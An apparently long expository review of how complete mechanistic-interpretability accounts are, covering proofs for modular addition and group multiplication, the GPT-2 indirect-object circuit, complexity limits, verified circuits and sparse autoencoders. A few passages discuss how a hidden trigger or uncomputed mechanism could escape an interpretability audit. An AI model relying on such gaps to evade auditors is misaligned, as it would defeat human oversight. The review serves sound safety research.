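Suppose an account leaves out 100 small terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are independent, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.1. But a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a sum of 1, ten times the typical value.

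In the proofs about finding the largest number, the attention weights depend on a product of several matrices, which is very close to a simple pattern. To save steps, the researchers tried approximating each matrix before multiplying. Each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound on accuracy useless. Multiplying the matrices first avoids this problem but doesn't save those steps.

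Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in a trained network. If they are right, researchers could find every mechanism in a large network and still be unable to prove anything useful about it, because the leftover noise would make the bound too loose. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical errors instead of worst-case ones.

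### The clock account of modular addition

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face. With modulus 113, 100 + 50 is 37. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs, so running a network on all of them is an easy way to prove exactly how accurate it is. But this doesn't explain how the network gets its answers, and it soon becomes impractical for larger tasks. Adding three numbers already gives 1.4 million inputs.

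A proof based on an account can be much shorter than one that runs the network on every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compares the computation each approach needs for one layer of neurons. Running a layer of 512 neurons, each receiving 128 numbers, on all 12,769 inputs takes about 837 million multiplications. An account good enough to bound the layer's behaviour from its weights alone would reduce this to on the order of 78,000 steps.

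Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known account of such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs. It first memorised those pairs and much later learned to add the others, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The researchers wrote that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm" the network had learned.

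According to their account, the network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle k times. The network then combines the positions of a and b with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. Researchers later named this algorithm the clock.

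One frequency isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. At frequency k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

The evidence was strong by the standards of the field. The five-frequency formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything else from its scores improved the predictions. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas left the accuracy unchanged.

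But the account described the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons without explaining how the neurons turned one into the other, so Yip and colleagues said the layer was still a black box. The identity above requires multiplying two inputs, which a single ReLU neuron cannot do.

### A second algorithm, and a mechanism in the leftovers

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that similar networks could learn a different algorithm, which they called the "pizza" algorithm. They varied how freely the attention heads could adjust their weights. At one extreme, the heads always gave a and b equal weight, so the network could only average their two positions on the circle.

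The midpoint of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, at the angle w(a + b)/2. The neurons then double this angle. The midpoint is also closer to the centre when the two points are further apart, which gives the scores an extra factor:

| Algorithm | Score for the answer c |
|---|---|
| Clock | cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Pizza | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| × cos(w(a + b − c)) |

Zhong and colleagues could therefore distinguish the clock and pizza algorithms by testing whether the scores depended on the difference a − b. The clock account was based on networks with one kind of attention, so it left out the pizza algorithm. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle for a given frequency, their midpoint is at the centre, and the pizza algorithm gets no information about the answer from that frequency.

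Yip and colleagues note that Zhong's team had confirmed the doubling of the angle by running the layer on every input, which showed that it happened but not how. Yip's team set out to prove a bound on the layer's error without running it on every input, and this forced them to find out. They studied a network with modulus 59 and fixed attention. Each neuron responds most strongly at a particular angle φ, and its output weights follow a wave shifted by twice that angle. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread angles, their total contribution would be an integral with an exact value:

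∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full circle. The actual network approximates the integral with a finite number of neurons, in the same way that one can estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles.

Yip and colleagues proved that the approximation is off by at most 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on which of the network's four frequencies is used. The true error, which they found by running every input, is only 3% to 5%. The proof is valid, but its bound is loose because they could not efficiently explain how errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel.

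They also found that the pizza account was incomplete. The pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the network's scores, but the clock formula explained 98%, even though this was supposed to be a pizza network. The cause lay in a small part of the neurons' input that the account had ignored. For most neurons, one frequency accounted for more than 96% of the variance in the input. The next largest frequency was almost always exactly double the first, and it added a term to the scores proportional to

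−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, cos(w(a − b)) is −1, so this term favours the correct answer just where the pizza algorithm fails.

The last few per cent of variance, which the account left unexplained, contained a mechanism with a specific function on a particular set of inputs. Yip and colleagues found it by comparing the network's scores with the formula the account predicted and trying to explain the difference. Someone who judged the account by the share of variance it explained could easily have dismissed the remainder as noise.

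### Two accounts of group multiplication

The 113 numbers form a group under modular addition, and a network can learn to combine the elements of any finite group. Much of this research uses S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives one of 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, x and y, and has to output the rearrangement z that results from combining them.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, extended the clock account to such groups. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix ρ(x) to each element x so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. In this account the network turns x and y into matrices, uses its neurons to multiply them, and gives each possible answer z the score

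trace of ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z)⁻¹

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens for the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is again the clock formula.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Dashiell Stander and colleagues recreated this experiment for S₅ and S₆, the group of rearrangements of six objects, but "came to different conclusions". Their account uses cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. For example, S₅ splits into five blocks of 24 rearrangements according to where the first object ends up. A typical neuron is inactive when the correct answer lies in a particular block. Otherwise it activates and raises the scores of the elements outside that block, so that together the neurons eliminate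 the wrong answers.

Two teams had studied the same kind of network on the same task, and each had evidence for a different algorithm. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together.

The missing structure is a small set of vectors that the matrices only permute. For S₅, the set that the networks use most often consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement of five objects rearranges the vectors in the same way. Wu and colleagues call this a ρ-set. A group of neurons built on it gives z the score

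−Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ × ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)]

The sum runs over all pairs of vectors b and b′ in the set, and a is a fixed vector. If z is correct, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the "do nothing" element, so the first factor is bᵀb′. Pairs with b = b′ contribute nothing because the ReLU gives zero. If the vectors have length 1, every other pair has bᵀb′ = −¼, the lowest value possible, and the minus sign in front makes the score as high as possible. If z is wrong, the matrix moves some vectors onto others, so some of the pairs have a first factor of 1 instead of −¼, which lowers the score.

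This account also explained why Chughtai's networks learned one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the first representation and ten for the second. Since a group of neurons needs one neuron for every pair of vectors, the first requires only 25 neurons and the second requires 100.

### Testing each account by the bound it can prove

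Stander and colleagues supported their coset account by intervening on parts of their networks. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that they knew the account could not describe, and the effects were in the same direction as before. Passing the test was therefore only weak evidence for the account.

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs instead. Their program uses the account and the weights to build an idealised network that follows the account exactly. It then calculates the margin by which the correct answer outscores every other answer in the idealised network, and how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right on any input where the margin is larger than that difference. Because the ρ-set formula depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, the margin is the same for every input, and the program can find it by running the idealised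 network once.

They trained 100 networks on S₅ and obtained these results:

| Basis of the proof | Networks | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100 | 100% |
| Coset account | 100 | 0% |
| ρ-set account | 100 | 50.4% |
| ρ-set account, without networks known to depart from it | 55 | 91.7% |

The proofs from the ρ-set account took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The advantage would grow for larger groups, since the time for the proofs is proportional to the square of the group's size, while the time for running every input is proportional to its cube. Chughtai's account could not provide such a shortcut because it did not explain the neurons' multiplication.

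The 50.4% average is misleading because few networks were near it. The program proved an accuracy close to 100% for about half of the networks (at least 95% for 45 of the 100) and proved nothing for most of the others. The researchers examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not follow the account. In some, the vector a varied from pair to pair, and in others, some pairs were missing. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams described, so neither description would have distinguished these networks from the rest.

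The coset account may be correct despite its score of 0%. Many sets of weights fit its description, including some that would make the network perform badly, and the program's bound has to hold for the worst of them. Wu and colleagues also had to choose how to turn the informal account into a program, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A tight bound is good evidence for an account, but a useless one could mean either that the account is wrong or that nobody has found a good way to use it to compute a better one.

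### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

By 2024, neural networks seemed to use two algorithms for modular addition, the clock and the pizza. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both are versions of a single strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

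The theorem doesn't help directly with 113, which is prime, but a neuron can respond to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. At frequency 14, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105. Each frequency narrows the answer down to such a group, and several frequencies together leave only one candidate. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their formula implies that, for modulus 113, four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of separating the correct answer from all others by a tenth of its score, and that six are enough for a modulus ten times as large.

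They tested the account on networks with up to four layers and many training settings. They found that first-layer neurons receive a plain sum of one wave in a and one in b, without the products of waves that Nanda described. They also found that the secondary frequencies become rarer in wider networks. The mechanism that Yip and colleagues discovered may therefore matter in one network and hardly exist in another trained on the same task, so a completeness claim has to specify the exact model it covers.

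Seven months later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and concluded that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined all the neurons with the same frequency together, instead of one at a time, in 703 trained networks with modulus 59. One network they examined was a model that Zhong's team had published as an example of the clock. The inputs to its neurons formed a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, and its neurons' activity depended on a − b, a dependence that Zhong's team had treated as the mark of a pizza network.

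Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also identified a new form. In networks that receive a and b side by side instead of added together, the neurons' inputs keep the two positions separate, so they form a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc. The disc is a flattened version of the torus, so the researchers regard all these networks as one family. All five members of McCracken's team also worked on this second study, so it is not an independent check of the first. The clock formula for the scores has held up better than the description of the steps that produce them.

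The most recent revision concerns modular multiplication. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained to multiply use all frequencies about equally, whereas networks trained to add use only a handful. This suggested that the multiplication algorithm would be harder to describe. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent complexity to the earlier study's method, which looked for waves along the ordinary order of the numbers. That order suits addition but not multiplication.

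With modulus 7, for example, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so we can multiply two of these numbers by adding their exponents. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents 2 and 3 and get 3⁵, which equals 5 modulo 7, as does 12. When we list the numbers in this order, we see that the network again uses only a few frequencies and does the same kind of addition on a circle. The earlier researchers had all the weights and activations they needed, but they described them in terms that hid the pattern.

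This revision is unlikely to be the last. McCracken and colleagues do not know why some networks learn only a few frequencies while others learn all of them, and they ask whether the networks learn "something significantly different that both we, and prior work, fail to see".

### What a bound on accuracy rules out

A true bound on accuracy doesn't show that an account includes every mechanism. The simplest example is a proof by running the network on every input, which gives the best possible bound without identifying any mechanism.

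A bound derived from an account can still limit the effect of what the account has missed. If Wu's program certifies an input, this proves that anything missed, including mechanisms nobody has thought of, is too weak to change the network's answer on that input.

A proof about accuracy can still miss a mechanism in two ways. First, the mechanism can act on inputs that the program did not certify. A bound of 95% on S₅ leaves up to 720 of the 14,400 pairs uncovered, and a hidden trigger could be just one of them. Second, the mechanism can affect something other than the top answer. Even a proof of 100% accuracy would not rule out a mechanism that slightly changed the scores of the wrong answers. This hardly matters for a network that only multiplies rearrangements, but it would matter for a language model, where people may care about much more than whether one answer is correct.

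A tight bound may not identify the mechanism it was based on. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Two teams could therefore prove the same bound from different accounts. People would still have to decide whether they had proved the statement they needed, as they do with a theorem in Lean.

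## A circuit in GPT-2 and the problem of testing every subset

Nobody can run a language model on every possible input, so researchers usually test accounts of language models by ablation, which means removing parts of the model. In 2022 a team from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a strict definition of a complete circuit. If one removes any set of the circuit's parts from both the circuit and the full model, the two should still behave alike. The team's own circuit in GPT-2 has 26 parts, which gives about 67 million combinations to test. They tried only a few, and the circuit failed badly on some of them.

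### How GPT-2 picks the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They generated the sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

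A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Wang's team measured success by the logit difference, the right name's score minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher score in 99.3% of the sentences. The logit difference ignores every word except the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for GPT-2 small on the same task.

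GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The researchers worked backwards from the output. At each step they replaced a head's activity with its activity on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and checked whether this disturbed the parts they had already found. They ended up with 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the word after it |
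| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same thing, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Replace the name movers when these are missing |

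At the time, this was the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. But the circuit covers only attention heads, and the researchers left the layers of neurons running throughout. Ablating any single layer of neurons after the first did little harm, but ablating all of those layers together made the model prefer the wrong name. The neurons therefore do something essential that the circuit doesn't describe.

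### Heads that take over when others fail

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Backup heads that had previously contributed little now copied the name to the output, and one of the negative name movers began to raise the correct name's score instead of lowering it.

The researchers included in the circuit the eight substitute heads that had an effect above 2% and were not already in another class, a choice they described as arbitrary. Four of the eight resemble the name movers. The other four behave differently, and one attends to the second "John". The researchers suspected that the substitutes arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them, but they did not test this.

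A name mover and its backup can each look unimportant when ablated alone, so researchers have to ablate heads in combination to find both.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The formal criteria compare the model M with the circuit C. F(C) is the average logit difference when researchers ablate every head outside C by replacing its output with its average over sentences with three different names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps what all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. C∖K is the circuit without the heads in a set K.

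| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | \|F(M) − F(C)\| is small |
| Completeness | \|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)\| is small for every subset K of C |
| Minimality | For every head v in C, there is a set K of other heads in C such that removing v changes F(C∖K) substantially |

The circuit was reasonably faithful. On its own, it reached a logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance. It also met the minimality criterion, although for some heads the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

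The completeness test is meant to catch duplicates. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the whole task. An account that describes only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if we let K be the whole described circuit and remove it from both the account and the model, the account has nothing left while the model still works, and this large difference in performance reveals the duplicate.

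### Fewer than thirty subsets out of 67 million

A set of 26 heads has 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 subsets, and Wang and colleagues considered it impractical to test them all. They chose subsets in three ways:

- They picked ten at random.
- They removed each class of heads as a whole.
- They built ten sets by a greedy search, which repeatedly looked at ten randomly chosen heads and removed the one that made the difference between circuit and model largest.

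The random subsets and the whole classes produced only small differences, which suggested the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness is coincidentally also 87%.) The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, such as one with two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The researchers could not say what these sets had in common, so they knew the circuit was incomplete but not what was missing.

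Ten random subsets are weak evidence of completeness. Even if 26% of all subsets, about 17 million, produced a large difference, ten random draws would still have a 5% chance of including none of them.

The team also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads. It was more faithful than the full circuit, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the model's. In tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads, it was much less complete, but under the greedy search the two circuits did about equally badly. The easier tests could therefore distinguish a poor account from a better one, but they could not show that the better one was complete.

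Testing every subset of this circuit might be possible now. If each comparison took a tenth of a second, one machine would need about 78 days, and the work is easy to divide among many machines. But every additional head doubles the number of subsets, so one machine would need more than three million years to test a circuit of 50 heads at the same speed.

Even a perfect score on every subset would apply only to sentences like the ones tested. The researchers used their account to design harder sentences, in which a remark such as "Mary had a good day" comes before John hands over the drink. Both names now occur twice, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. The account had correctly suggested a weakness, but the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which the account did not cover.

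### How the score depends on the ablation

The figure of 87% also depends on how one removes the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured the same circuit with several reasonable variations of the method. They substituted activity from a single altered sentence instead of average activity, ablated connections between heads instead of whole heads, or ablated heads at every word instead of only at the words where the circuit doesn't use them. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, which means the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the whole model does. Others gave scores below 0%, which means it ranks the wrong name higher.

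Since the circuit consists of specific connections at specific words, the fairest test is to ablate all other connections and positions. This test gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues think that with different ablations the original team would have been much less confident in the circuit and might have included different connections.

The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are both 2. If we average first, the model's average is 2.5 and the circuit's is 2, so the circuit recovers 80%. If we compute a percentage for each sentence and then average, it recovers 125%. Wang's team averaged first, which gives their circuit lower scores. Averaging first also hides large differences between sentences, including some where the circuit scored tens of thousands of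 per cent. An average near 100% can therefore result from errors in opposite directions.

These disagreements can persist even when people know exactly how the network works. Miller's team found this in tiny transformers that a program had compiled from known algorithms, without any training. One of these transformers calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries information about the position of each character, which is the same for every text of a given length. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information and breaks the network, so that test includes the connection in the circuit, but a test that replaces its activity with activity from another text excludes it because nothing changes.

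The two ablations give different answers because they define different tasks, so neither answer is wrong. In GPT-2, setting heads to zero tests for everything the model needs to produce the right name, including whatever makes it produce a name at all. Replacing the heads' output with an average over similar sentences leaves that second part in place, so it tests only for what the model needs to choose the right name. A claim that a circuit is complete must therefore specify the ablation it applies to.

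### Statistical tests of the same circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, looked for tests that don't require a search through subsets. They tested six published circuits for three ideal properties:

- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to do better than the other.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit has been removed, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the performance of the original model.
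- **Minimality.** Removing any connection in the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant one that the researchers added at random.

Independence bears most directly on completeness. If the rest of the model still does better on the sentences where the full model does better, some information relevant to the task lies outside the circuit.

Two circuits in compiled transformers had all three properties, but the indirect object circuit had none. About 20% of its connections could be removed with little effect on its faithfulness, and it left out other parts of the model that mattered. It still matched the model better than random circuits did, even ones with 90% of the model's connections.

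Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data show no significant departure from the ideal, so a defective circuit can pass when there are too few data to detect the departure. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a defective circuit would pass.

Despite these results, researchers still use the circuit as a reference answer for testing newer methods. This is risky because a method that uses a different ablation may correctly find a different circuit and score lower for it. An AI auditor that reports the same circuit as Wang's team may also have remembered it from published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's "canonical heads", citing published work that it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

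### What theory says about the cost

There are limits to what any search method can do. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analysed many questions about circuits, including whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network on a given input.

They proved that this question and many others are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Some of the questions are probably even harder. The questions remain hard when restricted to networks with few layers, and for many of them, no known efficient algorithm gives even approximate answers.

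The hardness results concern the worst case, and their proofs cover networks made only of layers of neurons, which transformers also contain. A trained network may have structure that makes it easier to analyse. Group theorists could not check infinitely many possible groups one by one either, but they succeeded by finding facts that covered whole classes of groups at once. The hardness results show that no efficient method will work for every network unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently, but they leave open whether researchers can find similar facts about a particular network.

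Adolfi and colleagues also identified an easier goal, which they call a quasi-minimal circuit. It works and contains at least one component whose removal breaks it, but it may also contain any number of useless ones. To find one, we can order the components and remove them one by one. The full network works and an empty one doesn't, so at some point a single removal breaks it. We can find such a removal among 1,024 components in ten tests by testing the halfway point and then halving the remaining range each time.

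This is useful for switching a behaviour off, but it is little evidence of completeness. Adolfi's team suggest that it may explain some misleading results in the field. A researcher removes a component, sees the behaviour disappear, and treats this as evidence for the whole circuit, although it is evidence only for that component's role.

### Eight circuits that pass every test

The complete circuit is hard to find and to recognise, and there may be more than one. Méloux and colleagues examined networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation, and found many that fitted equally well. Sun and Toneva point out that this makes it hard to verify that any one interpretation is complete.

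A toy network from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how this can happen. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It combines its six components with ⊕, which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1 and 0 otherwise.

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = 0

Any value combined with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. The network's output is simply x₂.

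The component v₁ alone reproduces this output, but so do v₂ and v₄ together, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. The circuit {v₂, v₄} also passes the completeness test for all four of its subsets:

| Components removed | Output of the rest of the circuit | Output of the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| None | x₂ | x₂ |
| v₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ |
| v₄ | x₁ | x₁ |
| v₂ and v₄ | 0 | 0 |

Sixteen of the network's 64 possible subsets output x₂, and all of them pass the completeness test perfectly. Eight of them also meet the minimality criterion because they leave out the useless v₆. These eight contain between one and five components, and some pairs have no component in common. Even testing every subset of a proposed circuit would give no reason to prefer one of the eight to the others.

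The phrase "all the mechanisms" could mean enough components to explain the output, in which case v₁ is a complete answer, or it could mean every component that affects the output. Removing v₂ from the full network changes the output, so under the second reading the circuit {v₁} misses four components. The completeness criterion does not detect them because it only removes components already in the circuit.

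We could strengthen the criterion by also removing components outside the circuit. In the toy network, only circuits that contain all of v₁ to v₅ would then pass. For GPT-2 small, this would mean testing subsets of all 144 heads, and there are more than 10⁴³ of them.

An exclusion claim needs the stronger reading. Two components that cancel on every tested input may not cancel on others, and further training could change one without changing the other. An auditor looking for dangerous mechanisms would want to know about both, even if neither is needed to explain what the network does now.

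### When two accounts count as one

Some of these accounts may differ only in unimportant ways, in which case we could count them as one, as group theorists do with isomorphic groups. Sun and Toneva propose a similar rule for interpretability, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

In the toy network, {v₂, v₄} and {v₃, v₅} describe the same calculation in different places, so the rule treats them as equivalent. Two more of the eight circuits are copies of this calculation, so removing duplicates still leaves five distinct accounts. The circuit {v₁} remains separate because a network containing only v₁ would implement that account but not the other four.

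Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample. They create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then measure how similar the variants' internal activity is. If the variants of one model are no closer to their own original than to the other model, the two models probably share an interpretation. The method gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it cannot distinguish the models.

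They first tried this on transformers with known algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged only 0.01.

On the indirect object task, they compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models, another family of language models, for which earlier research had found a different circuit. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with the earlier research. If this pattern holds more generally, people could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one.

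The method cannot establish completeness, though, because it starts from a circuit that somebody has already found. If that circuit omits a component, the method treats the component as irrelevant and alters it freely.

For safety, we may not need to choose between accounts. If every account that fits a network rules out a certain danger, it doesn't matter which is right. But if they disagree about the danger, calling them equivalent would hide the disagreement that matters most. A rule for merging accounts therefore must not merge any that differ on the property the safety claim is about.

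### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad and colleagues replace tests on sampled inputs with proofs. They use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output that hold for every input in a continuous region. To certify a circuit, they run it beside the full network and use the verifier to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. Their basic search starts with the whole network and goes through the components in turn, removing each one if the verifier can still prove the claim without it.

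They prove two kinds of agreement:

- **Input robustness.** The circuit stays within the tolerance for every small change to a given set of images, while the components outside it are fixed at a constant value such as zero.
- **Patching robustness.** The circuit stays within the tolerance on the given images, whatever activity the components outside it take from any image in the region.

Patching robustness partly answers the objection that results depend on the choice of ablation, because it covers a continuous range of replacement values instead of one. Like a compact proof, it also puts an upper bound on the effect of anything the circuit leaves out.

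The experiments used image classifiers of the kind that researchers use to compare verifiers. For each dataset, the team compared circuits found by sampling with circuits found by proof. These are the results for input robustness:

| Images | Sampled circuits that stay within the tolerance throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
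| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sizes count neurons for MNIST and filters, which are small pattern detectors, for the others. Every proved circuit stayed within the tolerance throughout its region. Most of the sampled circuits did not stay within it. They were only slightly smaller and took less than a second to find. Results for patching robustness were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with ordinary ablations met the stricter standard, and the proofs took up to 90 minutes on average.

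The team also found a way to avoid testing every subset. Suppose that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. If the network fails without a certain group of components, every circuit that contains none of them must fail too, so a working circuit must include at least one. In a network of 26 components, one test showing that a single component is indispensable would rule out half of the 67 million subsets. The smallest set that includes at least one member of every such group gives a minimum size for any working circuit. In some runs the search had already found a circuit of that size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

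This shortcut assumes that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. That is false for the toy network, where v₁ works alone but fails together with v₂. It may also be false for the indirect object circuit under ordinary ablation. When Shi's team removed more and more of that circuit's connections, its faithfulness sometimes improved, possibly because of the negative heads. Hadad's team proved that the assumption holds under three conditions. Circuits must be required to have both kinds of robustness, the region for patching must include the region for inputs, and any activity that different components can reach separately must also be reachable in combination.

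The proofs cover only small changes to chosen images, so they could still hold if the circuit left out a mechanism that responds only to a different kind of image. They also don't explain what the components in the circuit do. Hadad and colleagues tested no language models, and they acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited for the most advanced networks.

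## Large language models: how much of the computation is accounted for

The GPT-2 circuit covers one behaviour. To account for everything a language model does, researchers need to describe all of its activity, or all of its weights, in parts that people can understand. Since 2023 they have mostly tried to do this with sparse autoencoders and related methods, and they can measure how much these methods leave unexplained. By some measures the methods now account for most of the activity in the models they are applied to, but the unexplained part is still large enough to hide many mechanisms. Researchers also disagree about whether a definite list of features exists.

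### Features plus an error

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one point in a model, a list of numbers x, and rewrites them as

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction that stands for one feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. An f is never negative and is usually zero. The error is whatever the features fail to reproduce. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet, training minimised the average of

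loss = |error|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

where the vertical bars stand for length. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a layer has three activations, currently (5, 4, 1), and b is zero. The dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). If their activities are 2 and 5, the two features add up to (5, 4, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0, 1). With λ = 2, the loss is 1 + 2 × 7 = 15. A third feature in the direction (0, 0, 1) would remove the error, but the loss would rise to 2 × 8 = 16. Training therefore favours leaving the third activation unexplained. (It also favours slightly understating the first two features, since smaller activities cost less.)

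The loss does not depend on what the model does with the third activation, which could be noise or could determine the model's answer.

### What the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left out

In 2024 the Anthropic team trained three dictionaries of features on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or part of a word). The features explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

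| Features in the dictionary | Dead features |
|---|---|
| About 1 million | 2% |
| About 4 million | 35% |
| About 34 million | 65% |

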